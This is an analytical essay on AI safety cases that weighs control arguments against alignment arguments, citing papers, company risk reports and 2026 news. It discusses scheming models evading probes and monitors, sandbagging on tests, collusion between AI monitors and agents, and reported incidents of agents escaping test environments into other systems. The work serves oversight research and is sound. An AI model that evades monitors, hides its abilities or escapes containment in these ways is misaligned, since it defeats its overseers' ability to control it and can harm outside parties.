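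Balesni and colleagues had already tried to combine arguments in 2024, with control as the main one and alignment as support. In their example, a company cannot argue that its agent is unable to scheme, because the agent does well on tests for scheming reasoning. The company also cannot argue that the agent is unable to do harm, because a simulated attack succeeds about half the time without safeguards. After two failed attempts at a control argument, the company adds probes that look for signs of harmful behaviour in the agent's internal activity. The automated checks now miss 1% of attacks, and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those the checks flag. These failures add up instead of multiplying, since the reviewers see only what the checks flag, so 1.495% of attacks get through. Half of those fail because of the agent's own mistakes, which leaves a success rate of about 0.75%.

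The company does not let the red team train the agent to evade the probes. Balesni and colleagues think such a test would be too harsh and would reject even good safeguards. They instead imagine separate tests showing that the probes work in many different conditions and that the agent cannot deliberately evade them. They note that nobody had yet validated probes this way. Here the control argument no longer assumes a worst-case opponent and relies on another claim about what the agent cannot do.

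For the supporting alignment argument, the company puts the agent in 1,000 realistic situations that would tempt a misaligned system, and the agent behaves well in 99.9% of them. The company then uses probes again, this time to show that the agent was not pretending. Balesni and colleagues present the alignment evidence as a separate line of reasoning, but both arguments use probes, so both become weaker if probes do not work on a model that is really scheming.

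Dung and Mai give a reason to combine control with alignment anyway. They compared seven alignment techniques and found that the easiest ones to adopt share almost all of their weaknesses. They did not include monitoring or other control measures in the comparison, but they consider these promising additions because they differ so much from alignment techniques. However, how much control adds to debate depends on the type of control. Dung and Mai list collusion between AI systems as a clear weakness of debate, and it is also a weakness of any safeguard in which one model monitors another. Isolation is less vulnerable to collusion, so it should add more to a case based on debate than another AI monitor would.

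Control differs most clearly from alignment when the safeguards are isolation, fixed rules and human review, because the developer then doesn't have to show that any model is honest. The difference is still fairly clear when a developer can use a weak monitor and show that it is unable to scheme. A developer who needs a monitor about as capable as the agent has to treat both as adversaries or find evidence that the monitor is honest, and much of the difference disappears. Even then, the monitor has an easier task than the agent in the debate sketch. It judges another model's actions, and the developer can test whether it reports planted actions known to be harmful, whereas the debate agent has to be honest about research that nobody can readily check.

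## At what level of capability does a control argument stop working?

Safeguards that hold against one model may fail against a more capable one, so every control argument stops working at some level of capability. Clymer and colleagues describe two ways a developer could reach that level. The developer may no longer be able to show that its red team is as good as the model at finding ways past the safeguards, or tests may show that the model can get past even the best safeguards anyone could practically build.

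A developer's tests would reveal only one of these problems. If the bank's assistant beats every safeguard the bank tries, the bank can see the result and stop. If the red team has fallen behind, the tests still find no problem, because they don't include the attacks that nobody on the team thought of. The bank would get the same reassuring report as the year before, when its red team was still good enough to make the report reliable.

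### Can a red team keep up?

A red team has private knowledge of the safeguards, can try again after a failure, and can get help from AI. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages could keep it competitive with moderately capable systems.

Each advantage depends on conditions that may not last. The safeguards become harder to keep secret when models help build them, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. A model can also learn from any failures that go unnoticed. AI help improves as models do, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes plans to have models continuously test the company's security with simulated attacks. But the best available assistant is often the model under test or a closely related one, which might deliberately underperform.

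A superhuman system might still plan to evade safeguards in ways no person would think of. Clymer and colleagues offer the partial reply that a system cannot spend all its computing power on such plans because it has other work to do.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system has ten hours to do a task and can divert 1% of that time, or six minutes, to planning without anyone noticing. Even if it thinks a hundred times faster than a person, those six minutes are equivalent to only ten hours of a person's time, whereas a red team of five people working for a month has about 800 hours.

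The reply also depends on the copies being unable to share what they work out, since 10,000 copies of the system that pooled their plans would together have the equivalent of 100,000 hours. Time also matters less when one side is much more skilled. A chess program can beat a grandmaster while using a small fraction of the grandmaster's time. Clymer and colleagues say it is unclear how far their reply extends, and counting hours cannot settle that. A developer could measure how good a system's plans are when it has only six minutes, but would again have to trust that the system was trying.

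### Work that a machine can check

Clymer and colleagues expect monitoring to become difficult once systems do work that people cannot easily evaluate. Models in late 2026 already do some such work, but how much this weakens a control argument depends on whether machines can evaluate it instead.

In mathematics, people can often check a model's work even when the model is far more capable than they are. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in the subject. Few people could judge such a proof quickly, but once it is written in a formal language, a program can check every step, however ingenious. If people make sure that the program is sound, that the model cannot tamper with it and that the formal statement means what they intended, even a vastly superhuman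 model could not pass off a false proof as true.

The program checks only the proof, though. A model with access to a company's computers could do something harmful while producing a correct proof, so the developer still needs safeguards against that and a red team able to test them. Software is harder to check than mathematics because ordinary automated tests show that a program does what the tests cover, but not that it does nothing else. The code the bank's assistant writes could pass every test and still contain a hidden flaw.

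Research on AI safety is even harder to check. No program can check whether a proposed method would keep a more capable future model safe, and building that model to find out could be what people are worried about. Well-placed experts can struggle to answer even broad questions about AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure what to make of it. This is only indirect evidence, because METR was assessing the pace of research, not whether particular results were right.

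The amount of work to check is also a problem. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI said in September 2026 that its researchers got 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked. If checking a day of machine work took a third of a day, a researcher who checked all of it would have no time for anything else.

Models may also be getting harder to monitor. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, outperforms earlier models but is also better at avoiding monitoring. Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

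Control arguments therefore do not all stop working at the same level of capability. A developer might have a good control argument for a model that proves theorems on an isolated computer, but none for the same model when it recommends how to train its successor.

### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into another company's systems. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, which was then unreleased and had played no part in the July incident. OpenAI based this reassessment on its latest internal tests and expert judgement.

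"Critical" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that the policy committed the company to pausing development at that level while it worked out further safeguards. OpenAI acted because it could no longer show that Astra lacked Critical hacking capabilities, without waiting for proof that Astra had them. A safety case places the burden of proof on the developer in the same way. Since the inability argument about hacking had stopped working, OpenAI needed better safeguards to justify continuing.

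On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research environments, had red teams attack them and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that did not yet meet the new security standard. Fortune reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the July incident specifically.

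Any test environment depends on a claim, written down or not, that whatever runs inside it cannot get out. The July incident refuted that claim for one environment. This counts partly in favor of control arguments, because the failure was unmistakable and OpenAI could look for its cause. An alignment claim may not fail so clearly, since a model waiting for an opportunity can look well behaved until it acts. But developers write control arguments to find such problems before a model exposes them, and in this case the agents exposed the problem first and harmed another company.

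The July incident provides less evidence about the upper limit of control. OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools, though it did not say whether this gap contributed to the incident. A control argument can fail against even a fairly weak model if safeguards it assumes are missing.

The events of September are more troubling. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that agents got out of a secure environment again and that the upgrades made after July had not been enough. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) adds that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

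By then the company had red-teamed its improved environments, so the second escape is also evidence about its testing. Suppose a reviewer had thought OpenAI's testing was nine times as likely to be good as poor. Suppose that safeguards fail within a few months 10% of the time after good testing and 60% after poor testing. One failure would lower the reviewer's odds that the testing was good from 9:1 to 3:2. These figures are invented, but a reviewer should now want more evidence before accepting the same company's next claim of this kind.

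The events of 2026 show that control claims can be refuted and that a company may act on the refutation. This makes control arguments easier to correct than alignment arguments, but the next control argument could still be false. Learning from escapes is also tolerable only while each escape does limited harm.

Neither escape proves that every practical safeguard would fail, and OpenAI responded to the first by building stricter ones. However, the company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also says that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A safeguard is not practical if a company cannot sustain it while its rivals press ahead, so control could reach its limit before anyone runs out of technical ideas.

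Rivals may also believe they do not need to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. However, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) names Anthropic among the companies whose models accessed real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic's claim therefore needs the same kind of evidence as any other control or alignment argument.

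OpenAI's conditions for starting its largest training run are the best indication of where it thinks control stops being enough. It wanted to validate its safeguards in smaller runs, but it also wanted "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It did not say how much evidence it would need.

### What if the model is simply wrong?

Control researchers hope that people can use the first very capable AI systems to work out how to align far more powerful ones. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, expects the more powerful systems to be the ones that cause a catastrophe. He argues that the most important thing about the earlier systems is therefore whether their alignment research is right, and that a model trying to get past its safeguards accounts for only a minority of the danger.

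Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that this research is "slop", which looks fine at first glance but is wrong. People cannot safely test the research by building a superintelligence, so a company may think it has solved the problem and go ahead. This could happen even if no AI system deceives anyone on purpose. A sycophantic model might produce clever arguments for ideas its researchers already liked. If they asked it to criticise its own proposal, its criticism might also have flaws that they would miss.

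Wentworth calls estimates of 2% to 20% for the chance that an early system schemes successfully "pretty sensible", but disagrees about how much of the total risk this accounts for. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Wentworth's post was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but was unconvinced that control should get less than about 20% of safety research effort. Shlegeris thought it valuable to stop an early system from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, whatever came later.

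As a rough illustration of their disagreement, suppose there is a 10% chance of catastrophe from early systems and, if people survive those, a 50% chance from later ones. The chance of surviving both stages is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. Halving the early risk raises it to 47.5%, while halving the later risk raises it to 67.5%. On these numbers, Wentworth is right about where most of the danger lies, but control still helps. The gain from control would disappear if success with early systems made companies overconfident and raised the later risk from 50% to about 53%.

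About eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their central disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

A better reply for a safety case starts from control's assumption that the model is trying to do as much harm as it can. A model could deliberately make any mistake it might make by accident, so safeguards that reliably stop deliberately bad research should also stop accidentally bad research. Shlegeris briefly makes this point, saying that control would, as a special case, address some dangers that don't involve scheming.

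This reply works for errors that somebody can recognise. A red team can put known flaws into research papers and count how many the reviewers catch, but it cannot insert a flaw that it mistakes for good reasoning. Wentworth is worried about those flaws, which the model, the red team and the reviewers might all miss. A red team could be excellent at breaking into computers and still share the field's misconceptions about alignment.

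Evidence that a model means well would not solve this problem either, because, as Wentworth points out, a company could correctly conclude that a model was not scheming and still be misled by errors in its research. The debate sketch addresses the problem by counting innocent mistakes as failures, but the successful experiments with debate training used tasks with checkable answers. Wentworth's objection is therefore a reason not to rely on either kind of argument alone when using a model's research to decide how to build the next model. It is a much weaker objection to a control argument for work that people or machines can check.

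### Making the limit a rule

Developers could agree to stop where their safeguards are no longer enough. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits on their models. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies would promise to stay within these limits until they understood their models and could monitor them better. Eight days after the proposal, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

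Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do, which is close to one of the limits Clymer and colleagues describe. A company that could no longer make a control argument would have to stop rather than move on to an alignment argument that nobody yet knows how to support.

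OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Its models have gone from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest. Over that range, they progressed from the first fluent conversation to expert hacking and new results in mathematics, so a small change in the limit could greatly change what it allows.

A more basic difficulty is that perplexity describes a model before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists this among the measure's limitations, and also argues that companies could game it and would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning instead. The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning, so a limit based on perplexity alone would not have reflected any resulting change in the models, however much better they became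 at hacking. Pachocki's proposal does allow other measurements, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

In early December 2026 the idea was still a proposal. OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's figures on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. VandeHei and Allen (2026) found in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for oversight.

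Amodei wants Congress to require safeguards, with outside evaluators working inside AI companies and a 60-to-90-day pause before companies can use a new model to help develop the next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, objects that only large companies could afford such rules. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

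## What do developers' own safety documents rely on?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents explaining why they think it is safe enough to develop and use their models, and neither company relies on control alone. Anthropic's estimate of the risk depends heavily on evidence that its models are not badly misaligned. OpenAI wants evidence about both alignment and safeguards before it continues a major training run.

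### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covers risks from misalignment in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report describes the period up to 15 July and includes a model that Anthropic has no plans to release. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", which is higher than its earlier ratings.

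| Report | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025, on Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low |
| April 2026, on Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Low |

The ratings are not quite comparable, because the first concerned autonomous actions by a misaligned model that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe, while the latest concerns catastrophic harm in high-stakes settings. Still, the direction is clear, and Anthropic expected it. In April Anthropic wrote that it would have to make faster progress on reducing risks to keep them low. It also saw an achievable way to significantly improve on the alignment failures it had identified in Mythos Preview.

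In the August report, Anthropic also considers "unknown pervasive misalignment", meaning misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly without the company having noticed. It thinks this is very unlikely, but only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

If, for illustration, "very unlikely" means a 2% chance and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a model is misaligned in this way and the safeguards fail to deal with it is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. (The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because a misaligned model that nobody stopped might not cause one.) A control argument would have to assume that the model was misaligned, which would raise the figure to 40%. The alignment evidence would therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 50, and the safeguards would reduce it by a factor of 2.5. Without any alignment evidence, Anthropic would need safeguards that worked 99.2% of the time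 to get back to 0.8%.

Other readings of the two phrases would give different numbers, but under any natural reading the alignment evidence would account for most of the reduction in risk. So Anthropic has not replaced alignment evidence with control for this danger. Raising the safeguards' success rate from 60% to 80% would still halve the risk, whatever the chance of misalignment.

It is hard to show that a problem nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Suppose that, before testing, a company thinks a model has a 10% chance of being pervasively misaligned, and that its tests would detect such misalignment 80% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. But if the tests would detect it only 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 7%, and the risk in the example above rises from 0.8% to almost 3%. The company therefore needs to know how good its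 tests are at finding misalignment, which is harder to establish when models can recognise a test.

#### Safeguards that were not running

According to Axios, Anthropic claimed that it did not need a pause like OpenAI's, assuming it would follow the safeguards in the August report. Anthropic could still be relying on alignment evidence for unknown misalignment, since safeguards that would be inadequate against a thoroughly hostile model may be good enough for one that is probably well behaved.

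But the report also contains an example of a missing safeguard. In May 2025 Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, the filters were off for 133 million chats with contractors over the next eleven months. These filters protect against misuse rather than misalignment, but a similar gap would defeat any control argument, however well the safeguards had done in tests.

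Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing its August risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but came to value them because they disclose alarming information the company could have withheld. The August report left Mowshowitz moderately more positive, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

### Four types of claim

The conclusions in Anthropic's reports depend on many smaller claims. Some are about what a model can do, how it is disposed to behave, or the safeguards. Others are about the analysis itself, such as whether it has considered all the important dangers. The table gives examples from reports between 2025 and early 2026, with a possible defeater for each.

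| Type | Claim | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model cannot undermine its own alignment assessment | The model is better at deceiving testers than its test results suggest |
| Disposition | Experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make dangerous goals unlikely | Earlier models had the same problem and nobody noticed |
| Disposition | The alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent goals | The model recognised the tests and behaved differently in them |
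| Safeguards | Monitoring would detect a particular harmful action and people would respond in time | The monitoring does not cover the place where the model acts |
| Analysis | A short list of pathways represents the ways in which sabotage could lead to catastrophe | A model finds a way that is unlike any on the list |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins its sabotage section with the claims about disposition. Under "prior expectations", Anthropic considers its experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing coherently or subtly misaligned models for research. If researchers struggle to build a subtly misaligned model on purpose, ordinary training is less likely to produce one by accident.

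But it is weak evidence, because researchers usually work with smaller models and much less training than a company uses for its main products, and a method they have not thought of might come about by accident. Years of apparently good behaviour by earlier models are also less reassuring if the most worrying kind of bad behaviour would have escaped notice. Both arguments are weaker when a new model differs a lot from earlier ones.

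The alignment assessment is more direct, because it examines the model in question. In February, Anthropic reported no dangerous and coherent misaligned goals, but some limited misalignment that depended on the context. Safeguards can help more against limited misalignment. A model that goes wrong in one conversation out of a million has to get past the safeguards in that conversation, probably without preparation. A pervasively misaligned model would be much harder to contain, because it would have the same aims in every conversation, and also when the company used it to write monitoring software or analyse test results.

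The capability claim in the table comes from Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has to argue that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, because otherwise a good result would be weak evidence of alignment. Unlike the familiar inability argument that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, this one can remain useful after a model becomes capable of serious harm, provided that deceiving the assessors is harder than causing the harm. Like the inability argument for the judge model in the debate sketch, it depends on tests that might miss hidden abilities.

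### How Anthropic wrote its first report

Bowman (2025) explains in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that Anthropic originally planned a simpler case for its report on Claude Opus 4. The report would have made three largely independent arguments against catastrophic sabotage, based on inability, alignment and control, so that if one was wrong, the other two would still support the conclusion.

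None of the three arguments was strong enough. The inability argument was dubious because a model that nobody was monitoring or trying to stop could already do a fair amount of harm. The alignment argument almost worked, since Bowman was fairly convinced that current models had no hidden malign intentions, but Bowman could not rule out that something unusual in a conversation might make a model depart from its normal character. Even one such change might give the misaligned version an opportunity to do damage.

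Bowman thought developers knew what they would have to show about control. But neither Anthropic nor any other leading company had all the infrastructure to show it convincingly, and difficult trade-offs involving privacy and response times remained.

This partly supports the view that control arguments need engineering more than new research, but it also shows that the engineering can be a serious obstacle. In 2025 the alignment argument was closer to working than the control argument, even though the academic literature rated control as more practical. This may be partly because the models of the time seemed fairly benign. A company whose model behaved worse, or was harder to assess, could not count on the same advantage.

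#### Nine pathways and a few dozen claims

Anthropic started from the harm and listed nine pathways to catastrophe. Each is defined by a critical action that a model would have to take, such as tampering with the results of safety experiments, stealing its own weights or sabotaging government decisions. Each action could lead to a catastrophe without being one itself.

The authors then turned the evidence they had into a few dozen small claims, including some about the model's alignment and some about which monitoring would detect which actions. For each pathway, they wrote a couple of pages arguing from the relevant claims that the risk was low. A claim about alignment might be central to the argument for one pathway and matter little for another. This is more flexible than making three general arguments, since the company doesn't have to show that its monitoring works everywhere or that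 its model never misbehaves.

The method has two weaknesses. It needs the list of pathways to be representative, and the list took a lot of debate and revision. The arguments can also fail together, because they share claims. Bowman mentions a file permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways. Writing about a real system helped uncover it. Anthropic had spent more than two years on misalignment safety cases and had written a couple of detailed ones, but those were for hypothetical models, so there were no actual file permissions to check.

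Most of the work was finding out who would see it if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, whether an automated system would alert the people responsible, and how quickly those people would respond. Answering these questions for many scenarios meant talking to hundreds of people. A red team's measurement of how often a model gets past a monitor is of little use to a company that doesn't know who reads the monitor's alerts.

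The whole process took about six months. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Anthropic (2025) based its report mostly on evidence up to 20 August. The report appeared in October, when the public had been using the model for about five months, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model. Anthropic has since become faster, with the August 2026 report coming out a month after the period it covered. Bowman advised other developers who might want a good report in a year or two to attempt an adequate one immediately.

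Bowman prefers the term "risk report" because in other industries a "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of data on failure rates, which AI safety does not yet have. Anthropic had promised a more demanding affirmative case for models above a capability threshold it had not then reached. This case would have to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. That wording lets a developer use alignment, control or both.

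### OpenAI's rules for training

Anthropic's reports assess particular models, whereas OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 describe what such an assessment should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for frontier AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

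This moves the safety case from release to training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for models at the "Critical" level. The new guidelines apply to all frontier reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot wait until a model becomes dangerous to make the safety case.

The Chinese news article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu, describes three kinds of evidence that the documents should contain:

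- **Alignment training:** evidence that the developer has looked for flaws in its training data, tasks and grading that might teach a model to misbehave, and has tracked whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment:** evidence that the environment in which the model runs is secure, including the results of continual attempts by red teams to find weaknesses.
- **Monitoring:** evidence that the developer would catch nearly all misbehaviour of known types and respond to urgent alerts within a fixed time.

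OpenAI had given a similar list in August, when it announced a pause in some of its training. It described monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce one another, and said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. All three are necessary, so a team with excellent containment would still have to provide evidence about alignment.

Much of the evidence about alignment training concerns the developer's precautions. Fixing a badly designed training task removes one reason for a model to learn to cheat, but doesn't show that the model hasn't learned to cheat elsewhere. A developer following the guidelines would still have to explain why its precautions were sufficient. Buhl and colleagues tried to provide such an explanation with a theory of what debate training would produce.

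The monitoring requirement has a similar gap, because it covers only known types of misbehaviour. A developer can measure how many examples of these a monitor catches, but it has no examples of types that nobody has seen. Anthropic's "unknown" misalignment is hard to assess for the same reason.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model it had trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests, improved the model's alignment and the monitoring, and then restored limited access. The company relied on control to make up for the limits of its alignment evidence.

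#### Dissent, vetoes and pauses

The guidelines also include a process for reviewing a case. Once the document is finished, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.

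Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, but the company's leadership could reject its recommendations, so the group had less power than a veto would have given it. Policies at other companies also name who decides. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes a Google DeepMind policy under which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold.

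OpenAI also wants leaders to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), this is meant to make training teams take the initiative on safety and alignment. The leaders would be responsible for both the case and the response to any incident. This gives them a reason to care whether the case is correct, but it may also make them slower to call something an incident if doing so could hurt their reviews.

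OpenAI wants a plan ready to immediately pause every affected training run if someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Training should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time. These rules only work if the company knows which runs depend on which claims. Anthropic could tell that its file-permissions problem affected two or three pathways because it had already written down what each pathway's argument depended on.

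A related rule covers models found to be misaligned after the company has used them. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another or to grade its answers, so a misaligned model could influence its successors. IT之家 reports that OpenAI wants to be able to find every such use and undo its effects. A control argument limited to what a model could do directly would not cover this danger.

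OpenAI recommends that, after a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing parts of the training and seeing whether the misbehaviour goes away, and that developers then publish their conclusions. Such investigations could eventually supply some of the evidence that alignment arguments lack about how training shapes a model's motives. According to Bu, OpenAI was still putting these recommendations into practice and expected to revise them within weeks.

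#### The November account

On 18 November OpenAI described its safeguards in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which organises them by the stages of a model's life. During research, the priority is to contain the model. When OpenAI's own staff begin to use it, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. Once the public has access, the safeguards are meant to prevent misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

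This adds an order to the September list. Containment matters most at the start, when a model is still changing and results from last week's alignment tests may already be out of date. Later, a model that stays contained isn't much use, so developers need alignment tests and monitoring to justify giving it more freedom. On this account, control gives developers time to gather evidence about alignment, which they still need.

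OpenAI also gave a figure that outsiders could in principle check. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. People may take much longer to give that instruction. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its teams then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. If those times still applied in November, a model could continue for about an hour before anyone stopped it. A control argument would have to show that the model could not do unacceptable harm in that hour.

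### Who can check the claims?

Outsiders can examine the logic of a published safety document, but they can't see whether a monitor covers every training run or whether anyone reads its alerts. Companies also remove information that is commercially sensitive or dangerous to publish. Anthropic gave the full report on Claude Opus 4 to an internal team that had not written it and to METR, an independent evaluator. METR could also request information from many parts of the company. Both groups disagreed with some details but accepted that the risk was very low. Bowman says it took several attempts to work out what information METR should request and how to share it.

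On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. They are to assess the alignment of OpenAI's models as well as its safeguards and monitoring, so the programme covers both alignment and control arguments.

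Critics soon questioned how much the assessors would see. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot seemed much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo was to have six evaluators inside the company for four months. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had limited the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might be able to confirm a specific claim about that part of training, but could not tell whether OpenAI's safeguards covered the rest.

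Three former OpenAI employees say that companies do not yet know how to develop or deploy models safely without being able to monitor them, and that this ability is declining. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote this in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which they addressed to OpenAI's oversight bodies after the company dismissed all three. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and Korbak had investigated why models like Astra had become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. The three argue that companies should not make changes that further weaken the ability to monitor models while they depend on it.

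A decline of this kind would weaken both arguments. Written reasoning helps a monitor recognise a harmful action and helps testers judge whether a model behaved well for good reasons or because it noticed the test. OpenAI could not compensate for worse monitoring simply by relying more on its alignment tests, because those tests would lose some of the same evidence.

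## How should a reviewer weigh missing evidence against an untested assumption?

Any safety case for a frontier model will be missing some evidence. The gaps are easy to see in the debate sketch, because Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes blank and said which other evidence still needs research. A control argument can look more complete than it is, since each claim may be supported by either a test result or a reasonable-sounding assumption. A reviewer who counted blank boxes would prefer the control argument, even if an untested assumption left an equally large gap.

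### Three kinds of gap

Some evidence is missing only because nobody has collected it. If the bank has not checked that its block on unconfirmed payments is running on every server, an engineer can do so this week.

Other missing evidence depends on a research result that doesn't exist yet. For example, nobody can yet give an exploration guarantee for debate training, but researchers can say what it would have to show.

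Some assumptions have no known test. The bank assumes that its training would bring out any ability the assistant was hiding. If it did not, the bank would see the same results as if the ability did not exist.

The table sorts the main premises of the two arguments by each premise's biggest gap. Some of the placements are debatable, and several would change for a more capable system.

| Argument | Premise | Main gap | Reason |
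|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The safeguards are running and nobody can steal the model | Uncollected evidence | The developer can inspect and attack its own systems |
| Control | The system fails the proxy tasks even after training | Uncollected evidence | The developer can run the tests now |
| Control | A system that fails the proxy tasks could not cause the harm | Needs research | Developers don't know how well test tasks represent real dangers |
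| Control | Training draws out the system's real abilities | No known test | Nobody can tell successful hiding from a real lack of ability |
| Control | The system stays unable to cause the harm for the whole deployment window | Uncollected evidence | The developer can test repeatedly and keep the window short |
| Control | The red team is about as good as the system at finding strategies | Uncollected evidence, but no known test if the system is better than people | Planted flaws measure only the skills needed to find flaws that people can think of |
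| Control, with a capable AI monitor | The monitor would not help the system | Needs research | The monitor needs an alignment argument of its own |
| Debate | Training reaches the equilibrium | Needs research | Nobody has an exploration guarantee |
| Debate | Real research questions have stable arguments | No known test | Buhl and colleagues were not sure how to support this |
| Debate | The judges make few systematic errors | No known test where nobody can check the answers | Trials with known answers may not carry over |
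| Debate | Retraining keeps the error rate low during deployment | Uncollected evidence, if the premises above hold | The developer can check that it has set up the retraining correctly |
| Debate | The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm | Needs research | Nobody knows how an agent's errors would cluster |

A control argument has more premises that a developer could support now than an alignment argument does. But both arguments have some gaps that tests could fill and others that need more research.

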